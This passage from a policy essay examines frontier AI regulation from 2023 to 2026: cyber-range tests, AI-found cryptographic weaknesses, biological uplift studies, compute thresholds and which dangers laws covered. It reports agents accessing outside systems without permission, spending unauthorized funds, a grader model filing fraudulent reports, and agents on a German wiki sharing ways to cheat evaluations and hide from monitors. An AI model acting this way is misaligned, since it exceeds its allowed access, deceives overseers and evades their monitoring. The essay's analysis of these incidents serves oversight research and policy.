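A typical successful run was cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had spent five months building the simulation, and models solved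 it the first time AISI used it.

This test also has weaknesses, which Zorz lists. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, one of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real companies are also larger and messier, and mostly depend on cloud services that the simulation lacked.

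Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the design, published its assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. As quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, mainly those that fall short of basic standards, and thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

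OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model before AISI published anything. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said Astra had crossed its "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so they had reason to sound responsible and impressive. But by then a second developer had a model in the same class, about five months after the first.

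Danger did come "within a few generations" if that means within three years. It did not come in the very next generation after GPT-4, at least for cyberattacks, because the models of 2024 were poor hackers. The white paper's list of severe risks included catastrophic cyberattacks. A model that can take over a defended network alone for a few hundred dollars is well on the way to causing one, even if a catastrophe would require much more than one network.

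### The cryptography findings

Mythos Preview was also useful for cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private online. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results its researchers obtained with the model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

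The next findings did concern cryptography in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies nevertheless decided to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

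The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge how bad the weaknesses are without the details, but they can learn something from how the people who know the details behave. The US government had already urged a faster switch on December 2, and two companies do not normally rush to replace the cryptography in their own systems for publicity.

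This episode bears on Howard's premise that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. Here the developers themselves used the models, which produced information of great value to an attacker before any customer had access. Nobody has reported any harm from the episode, so it doesn't fully refute the premise. But if a thief had copied the findings, a rule that applied only from release would have come too late. The government learned of the findings because the companies reported them promptly, and Anthropic mentions no law that obliged either company to do so. The companies also argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a stronger argument against a pause than against a duty to report.

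### Attacks became faster and cheaper

The evidence on actual harm is weaker and arrived later. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies worried about attacks on hospitals and water plants, among other targets.

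For a while, the expected wave of attacks did not come. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted on September 22 that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He said the cause would be old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit at far greater scale, rather than new kinds of attack. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Yet *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a matching increase in exploitation.

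Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally made for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Such software was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. But the agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Its main complaint was that organisations that neglected basic precautions now had less room for error.

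The two November statements look inconsistent, since the rise that the NCSC reported on the 24th had supposedly begun before Horne spoke on the 3rd. Incidents take time to become known, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Attacks using AI could also have risen markedly while remaining few compared with the large number of newly discovered flaws. In either case, the trend is only about three months old, and the published statements include no figures for it.

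A faster, cheaper version of an old attack seems to count as uplift, even though criminals could already exploit these weaknesses. An attack that used to take a skilled person days, and now costs $168 in computing, is available to many more people and against many more targets. The NCSC's annual assessment, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it. Still, the attacks of autumn 2026 were a worse version of a familiar problem, well short of the catastrophe envisaged in the white paper.

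There are at least two possible explanations for the delay between dangerous capability and harm. The danger may always have been smaller than it looked, because real attacks need patience, money laundering and luck as well as technical skill. Or the precautions may have worked, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from the public while defenders fixed flaws. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which is right. Even if the precautions worked, they could only delay the harm. According to KBY Technologies, AISI's work suggests that open models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, trail the best closed ones by four to six months. The NCSC expects open models to match the December results during 2027. With that four-to-six-month lag, they would have caught up with the Mythos Preview of April 2026 between August and October, around when the NCSC began to see more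 attacks. The timing may be a coincidence, given what the agency said about old weaknesses and ordinary tools.

This claim therefore has the least support of the three behind the urgency. Officials had warnings, working tests and several months to act before the attacks increased, though it may turn out that they used those months badly.

### What being right about the speed does and does not justify

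Skeptics in 2024 had a good case on the evidence of the time, since the best models of that spring could barely hack at a beginner's level. If strict licensing had applied that year, the models it covered in its first two years would have had little ability to carry out cyberattacks. But skeptics could not justify inferring from weak models in 2024 that models would still be weak in 2026, and the more careful among them asked for evidence first rather than make that inference.

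The requested evidence came late. Mythos Preview was the first really persuasive public demonstration of dangerous hacking ability, and open models were then perhaps half a year behind. Few legislatures can write, pass and start to enforce a law in that time. A standard of proof that only a dangerous model could satisfy was therefore too high for anyone who wanted rules in force before the capability spread.

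Legislatures still had some time to wait, since nearly three years passed between the white paper and Mythos Preview. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the stronger SB 1047, so at least one state adopted a weaker law before the capability appeared. In the worked example, a legislature that waited until 2026 would have acted too late, but one that spent 2024 learning and legislated in 2025 would have been in time. Nobody could have known this in 2023, so the capability arriving later than feared does not show that acting early was a mistake.

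Suppose, though, that the warnings had been completely right and *q* was 0.9. Waiting is then worth 100 × 0.1 − 10 = 0, so an early rule beats it if the rule has more than a 10% chance of being well aimed. This low bar is the strongest argument for the pivot that follows from the warnings being right. But a rule with a 5% chance of being well aimed is worth −5, which is worse than doing nothing. The speed of progress determines how good a rule has to be, but whether a particular proposal was good enough depends on what it would have done.

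Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview and restricted its release accordingly, and AISI tested the model independently. These steps roughly match the standards the white paper proposed. The advice was sound in that a developer facing exactly the situation it described chose to act much as it recommended. A legal duty would have changed little here, but it would be more useful if a less cautious developer had the same model, or if Anthropic were under more commercial pressure.

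A licence for frontier models would also have done little about the attacks the NCSC described in November. Those attackers used cheap open models, stolen or resold access, and security flaws that organisations had left unfixed for years. Licensing might have delayed the spread of the strongest abilities if it had reached the developers of open models, many of whom work in other countries. The measures that protected people most directly included giving defenders early access, fixing flaws quickly and taking old systems off the internet. A government could have pursued all of these without defining a frontier model.

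Fast progress can make a rule obsolete even if it was sensible when written. AISI began in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, then moved on to small hacking puzzles and later to simulated networks. By December 2026, its hardest simulation had stayed useful for only one round of testing. If a legislature had written the best available test into law in 2023, developers would now be judged by a test that reveals almost nothing about what their models can do. On this point, the speed of progress supports Toner and Fist, who had called it premature to write specific assessments into law, and counts against anyone who wanted the details fixed early because they thought the danger was close.

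## Which dangers the proposals put first: misuse or loss of control

A model that can break into networks can be misused by someone who points it at a target, or it can break in by itself while working on a task that nobody meant to involve a break-in. The second case is at least a step towards loss of control, which means harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop. The 2023 proposals covered both dangers, but most listed misuse first and discussed it in more detail. That emphasis bears on the claim that the pivot was mis-aimed, because a rule designed around criminals and terrorists may not fit a model that misbehaves on its own.

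### The order of dangers in the 2023 texts

Anderljung and colleagues listed biological and chemical weapons first, then disinformation and cyberattack, and evasion of human control last. In their footnotes, they were more confident about the weapons risk than about evasion. For weapons, they cited experiments and wrote that such capabilities were "starting to emerge". They thought it unclear whether models would develop the ability to evade control, but rash to dismiss the possibility. They also treated proliferation, one of the three problems they identified, almost entirely as the risk of criminals and hostile governments getting hold of a model.

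They still gave their proposed test of controllability, which includes whether a model can deceive its evaluators, about as much space as their test for dangerous capabilities, and they expected controllability to be harder to test.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* also listed weapons first and loss of control last. It covered models that could pose a serious risk, for example by helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception (Federal Register (2023)). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described all three as national security risks in its notes on the order (CNAS (2023)).

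The difference is much larger in the tasks the order gave officials. The order had one subsection on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure and another on CBRN weapons. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on AI and CBRN threats, the Department of Defense had to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies, and the White House science office had to set up a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Companies had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the computing threshold for other models. Loss of control had no subsection and no comparable programme of work, but it did appear in the interim reporting rules, which required companies to disclose any tests they had run for self-replication, as well as tests related to biological weapons and software flaws.

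*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) treated the two dangers more evenly, attributing the risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". But it singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as the most worrying fields, and both are mainly misuse concerns.

AI companies published their first safety frameworks, written plans for finding and limiting severe risks, at about the same time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) lists two sources of catastrophe, first misuse and then "autonomy and replication". Anthropic called biological weapons its first area of effort. Yet the policy's appendix on autonomy tests is about five pages long, while the one on misuse tests is about one page. Anthropic already had a list of autonomy tasks, with a 50% success rate as the warning sign, but was still developing its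 biological tests with outside experts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and, last, model autonomy. It presented autonomy partly as a form of misuse, because autonomy would let people run large harmful operations that adapt and resist being shut down, but the most serious level included a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI had given the wider problem of control to a different team, which worked on aligning future superintelligent systems. OpenAI told the UK summit that it had promised this team 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. The division made some sense, but it left alignment mainly as a research problem, while misuse got thresholds that could stop a release.

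In 2025 OpenAI gave autonomy even less priority. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* tracked three areas, with biological and chemical capabilities listed first and cybersecurity second. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company moved long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards to a list of "research categories", which did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. About a year later, the company's agents were accessing systems without permission.

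### Why misuse came first

Governments already employed people to guard against weapons and hackers. Biden's order assigned its tasks to Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, which all had some relevant staff or authority. No department was responsible for software that its makers couldn't control. An adviser who wanted action within 180 days would naturally start with dangers that departments already handled.

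Misuse also seemed easier to measure. To test for uplift, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then compare their scores on the same task. To test for control, they need to know how a model will behave when there is no sign that anyone is checking. But some of the loss-of-control danger could be measured too. Anthropic could score whether a model was able to operate by itself, much as it could score hacking, though it could not easily score whether the model would act against instructions. The early frameworks therefore mostly measured abilities, even where they dealt with loss of control.

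The third reason for putting misuse first was persuasion. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) calls AI-assisted pathogens "an attractive political hook" that made the risk tangible. Officials who find an escaping AI far-fetched already accept that terrorists are a threat. In its March 2023 letter, written for the public, the Future of Life Institute had asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Later documents for officials were much less likely to open with that danger.

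Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known defence of putting misuse first to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He sorted the dangers by when they might arrive and asked senators to concentrate on the medium term. Within two or three years, he warned, AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. He placed systems that acted dangerously by themselves in a later period, so on this view misuse should come first, however large the other danger.

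Critics objected to this emphasis for different reasons. Leicht thought that the biological warnings had damaged the credibility of the people who made them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model lacks, so defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model. For instance, a marketer and a fraudster can make the same request for a persuasive email. If they are right, supporters of rules for models had emphasised the danger that such rules are worst at preventing. The objection is much weaker when a model breaks into a system without being asked, because the model's own behaviour is then the problem and its developer is well placed to fix it.

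### What the biological studies found

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. In the study, small teams played attackers and spent seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

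OpenAI published a larger trial days later. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with access averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but weak evidence that the models gave no help. OpenAI's trial had only about 25 people in each arm, so a modest real benefit could easily look like chance. Both studies also measured the quality of information or plans, and a plan is only a small part of making a weapon.

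The evidence looked more worrying a year later. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which its policy calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include better security against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow range of dangerous requests. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold requiring these protections, but said it could no longer rule this out. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, but the difference was much larger than in any of the 2024 studies.

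OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability and switched on the matching safeguards, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted under frameworks they had written voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, but Anthropic itself decided which protections were adequate.

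*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026 by the research group Active Site, reports a trial conducted in the laboratory rather than on paper. In it, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on practical tasks related to work with viruses. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely.

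| Study | Participants | What they did | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Small teams playing attackers | Plans on paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | +0.88 and +0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Small groups | Plans on paper | 63% against 25% |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% finished, not significant |

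The last two rows conflict less than they seem to, because a model can make a novice's written plan much better without supplying the manual skill that laboratory work takes. Cheap written tests therefore probably overstate how much a novice could achieve. The Active Site trial did not study people who already have laboratory skills and lack only knowledge, so it offers less reassurance about them. It also used models from mid-2025, which later ones have far surpassed.

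Amodei's forecast of two or three years was therefore partly right. By the middle of that period, Anthropic could not rule out serious uplift from its own model, but controlled laboratory evidence did not show that novices could use it. Hacking was the first of the feared forms of misuse to have strong public evidence, after Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anyone ranking the dangers by how soon they would arrive should have put cyberattacks above biological misuse.

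### Did the early warnings cost credibility?

In Leicht's account, advocates described the danger from pathogens so vividly that some policymakers thought it more urgent than it was. Evidence then suggested that current models posed little biological risk, and the advocates lost credibility. Leicht concedes that policy organisations usually hedged with care, but thinks their caveats got lost in short meetings and press coverage while people remembered the dire scenarios.

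The advocates have a good defence in the written record. Anderljung and colleagues had said that the models of 2023 did not yet seem dangerous in this way. Anthropic put its own model, Claude 2, at the level where any help with weapons was too unreliable to matter, and Amodei was talking about 2025 and 2026. The null results of January 2024 are consistent with all these statements. An official who felt misled had probably heard a simplified version of them. Leicht may mean exactly this, but he names no official or study.

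If the damage had been serious, it should also have shown in legislation, because leaving biology out would have been the easiest way to write a more credible bill after January 2024. But the bill California's legislature passed that August, SB 1047, covered CBRN weapons, and so does every later American bill that CSIS compared. Even the Trump administration included a biosecurity section in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

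The best evidence for Leicht's claim is the letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, because they complained of the lack of scientific evidence for mass casualties. The null results made that complaint easier to defend. But the members had other objections to the bill, and it is hard to know whether stronger biological evidence would have changed their minds. The early warnings may have made some officials trust some advocates less, but they did not discredit biological risk as a subject for law. Leicht made the claim in December 2024, before the companies switched on their stronger safeguards, so he was judging the warnings halfway through the period they covered.

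### The agents that went too far

For most of this period, there was little evidence of loss of control outside experiments that researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. That changed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI then set up a public page for similar cases, which listed 19 by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest dated from January and the latest from October 6, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

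In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning, but it went ahead anyway. In another, a model in testing paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it was not authorized to use, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". That happened on June 26, and OpenAI found out in September. In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

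The Australian case caused the most political trouble. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face breach. It emailed a public government inbox on September 10, 84 days after the event, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch. The agency that received the email took another five days to inform Australia's signals intelligence agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (quoted in Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that OpenAI's agents had also reached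 data on some American government websites.

A further episode became public only because outsiders found it. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German wiki to exchange advice on cheating in their evaluations and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to carry on. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

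Other companies' models misbehave too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's own reports on recent models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the Anthropic cases involve Mythos Preview. These numbers mostly reflect what each company chose to publish, so they cannot show whose models are worse.

The incidents were early and fairly mild cases of loss of control, the danger that the 2023 texts had put last. The agents clearly acted against their developer's intentions, but the harm was limited, and OpenAI may have been able to stop them easily. On the German wiki, the activity ended abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI had looked at the site. But the company had trouble noticing the agents, and an agent that goes unnoticed for two months is out of control in practice during that time, even if someone could have switched it off.

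They are serious evidence, however, against Howard's premise that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. OpenAI's staff were training and testing these models, which is a kind of use, but no customer was involved, and the agents entered outsiders' systems. A rule that applied only to AI products on the market would not have covered any of this.

### Whether rules for misuse would have caught them

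A misuse test of hacking ability would have shown that these models could get into a poorly protected website, because an agent needs the same skills whether or not a person has told it to break in. It would not have shown that they would do so to finish an ordinary research task. An official who read the results would have thought about misuse by customers, and the usual precautions against that are refusals, identity checks and account monitoring. These do little when the user is the developer and the request is innocent.

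Security rules have a similar gap. The executive order required companies to report how they protected a model's weights from theft by outsiders, but preventing the model itself from escaping is a different task. Anthropic had recognised this in 2023, when it listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks of merely possessing a powerful system.

The cause may lie in training, which misuse rules hardly cover. According to Forlini, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suggested that automated graders had rewarded the agents for successful cheating. In the hospital data case, the grader marked some of the model's answers wrong and others right, without consistently flagging how the model got them. OpenAI's corrections fit this explanation. The company improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended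 its monitoring to all such activity.

The white paper's proposals for regulation hold up better than its list of dangers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to start at development, and had suggested that regulators require reports of accidents above a certain severity. Regulators can impose such a duty without predicting which danger will come first. Whether it would have worked in June 2026 depends on the severity chosen and on whether the developer knew what its agents were doing. OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach about four weeks sooner than it did, but not before mid-August, whatever the law required.

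Voluntary disclosure filled the gap unevenly. According to Nolan, two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and it declined to answer. It brought in three outside researchers to examine that breach, but it set the terms itself and limited them to about a week of events and a few days in its offices. OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki by saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That was true, and three years of policy centred on misuse had not produced one.

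### Which dangers later laws cover

Legislators have since added loss of control, at least in the text of their bills. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six American state bills. All six cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. California's SB 53 was the first to list loss of control as well, and three others followed.

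| Bill | Status in mid-2026 | Lists loss of control | Deaths that make a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | "Mass casualties" |
| California SB 53 | Law | Yes | 50 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Yes | 50 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved | Yes | 50 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Under discussion | Yes | 50 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Under discussion | No | 100 |

The distinction between misuse and loss of control is less sharp than the third column suggests. A model that commits a crime with little human control might be following a criminal's general instructions or nobody's, so even SB 1047 would have covered some cases of loss of control. The newer bills also set a threshold of more than $1 billion in financial damage. Nothing in the published accounts of OpenAI's agents comes near either threshold.

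Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". SB 53 comes closest. It requires developers to report a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A prosecutor might argue that agents that taught each other to hide from monitors met the second condition, but OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test falls far short of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach clearly doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody was hurt.

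European law has a lower threshold for serious incidents, which include serious cybersecurity breaches and violations of fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable models must report them within days. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. So at least one regulator heard about the episode through a legal channel while members of Congress were still waiting for an answer.

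The newest US federal measure, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, returns to the priorities of 2023. The order, which followed Mythos Preview, sets up voluntary government oversight of frontier models and treats them mainly as potential dual-use tools, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its cybersecurity provisions include recruiting specialists and prosecuting crimes committed with AI. The order came out in June 2026, the month many of OpenAI's incidents took place, and before the company had told anyone about them.

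## How training compute was used to decide which models to regulate

A law on frontier AI has to define which models it covers. The proposals of 2023 mostly did this by training compute, measured in FLOP. A bad definition would make the pivot mis-aimed even if its supporters had ranked the dangers correctly, because the rules would apply to the wrong models.

### Why compute looked like a good trigger

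Officials wanted to hear about a dangerous model before its release, and ideally before its developer had built it. Test scores come too late for that, but a large training run requires reserving thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the company planning it can estimate the number of operations before training starts.

Compute also tracked capability fairly well. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took more than 60 times as many operations as training GPT-3 had in 2020, and GPT-4 was far better at almost everything. Epoch AI, which estimates the compute behind published models, calls compute a useful proxy for capability.

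A compute threshold was also attractive because large training runs were expensive, so it excluded university labs and most start-ups without a separate exemption. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost very roughly $100 million at the prices of the time, and SB 1047 used both figures to define the models it covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, adds that outsiders can check how much compute was used and that developers can't easily evade a threshold, since using less compute generally meant building a weaker model.

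### Counting the operations

For the main training run there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation.

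Training a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10^26 at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report. The same model would reach the US threshold if it were trained on about 4.2 × 10^13 tokens, nearly three times as many, and would stay under the EU threshold only if it were trained on fewer than about 4.2 × 10^12.

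GPT-4, the best model of 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by outside estimates. The EU's threshold was low enough to cover it, but the American threshold was about five times that estimate and could only cover later models.

### How compute and capability came apart

Algorithms kept improving, so a given level of capability needed fewer operations each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks, and estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in about 15 months, and the compute needed to match the example model's abilities will fall below the EU's threshold in under a year.

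Other estimates are lower. CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model of given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique saves almost nothing at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. This slows the spread of dangerous abilities to people with few chips, but the improvements still undermine the 10^26 threshold, because runs just below it are large enough to benefit.

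A developer can also get better answers by letting a model work for longer when someone uses it. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so for the example model, a short answer of 500 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and a long task of 50 million tokens takes 4 × 10^19. The long task uses 100,000 times as much computation, none of which counts towards a training threshold. Adding it to the count would hardly help, because it is about a millionth of what training took. A model that is harmless when it uses little computation on a task can be dangerous when it uses much more, and the user often decides how much it uses.

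The third cause is reinforcement learning after the main training run, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. Companies used it to build "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. These methods came into wide use at roughly the same time.

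Anthropic's own figures cover pretraining, the main training run, separately from the reinforcement learning that follows. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of the first stage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. The companies measure loss on different data, so the comparison within the Claude family is more reliable.

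California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute. The California Department of Technology's published definition covers the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". But an extra operation of reinforcement learning may add much more capability than an extra operation of pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability. The rule of thumb also no longer works for outsiders, because they would need to know how many attempts the developer had the model make during reinforcement learning.

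Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and capability, because a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs gains much of the larger model's skill. A model with 3 × 10^10 parameters trained this way on 10^13 tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below both thresholds, even if the larger model took a hundred times as much. Legislators can address this when a company distils its own models. The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act, for example, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Such a rule is harder to enforce against a foreign developer that collects a model's answers through ordinary customer accounts.

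### Most Claude models of 2026 fell below the American line

For years, people outside the companies could only guess how far these changes had gone. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as part of a debate with OpenAI about how to slow the most advanced development. He wrote that Anthropic had used under 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less, to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability and said public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

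This is the strongest evidence against the threshold. A Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" in Californian law, however capable it is, and Executive Order 14110 would not have required a report on it either, had the order survived. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on social media that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a narrow way of counting does not explain why the figure is below the threshold.

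But there may be important exceptions. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above 10^26. If they are, the threshold covered Mythos Preview, the model that mattered most. Nesov also guessed that one of the smaller Claude models gained some of its skill through distillation from a larger one. If so, a company might need at least one very large run to produce several strong models below the threshold, and a rule that identified the company would work better than one that identified each model. Nobody outside Anthropic can currently check either guess.

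Outsiders' overestimate of the compute is itself a problem for supporters, who had recommended compute partly because others could verify it. An inspector with access to a company's records could still do so, but public information was evidently not enough for analysts.

### How many models each line catches

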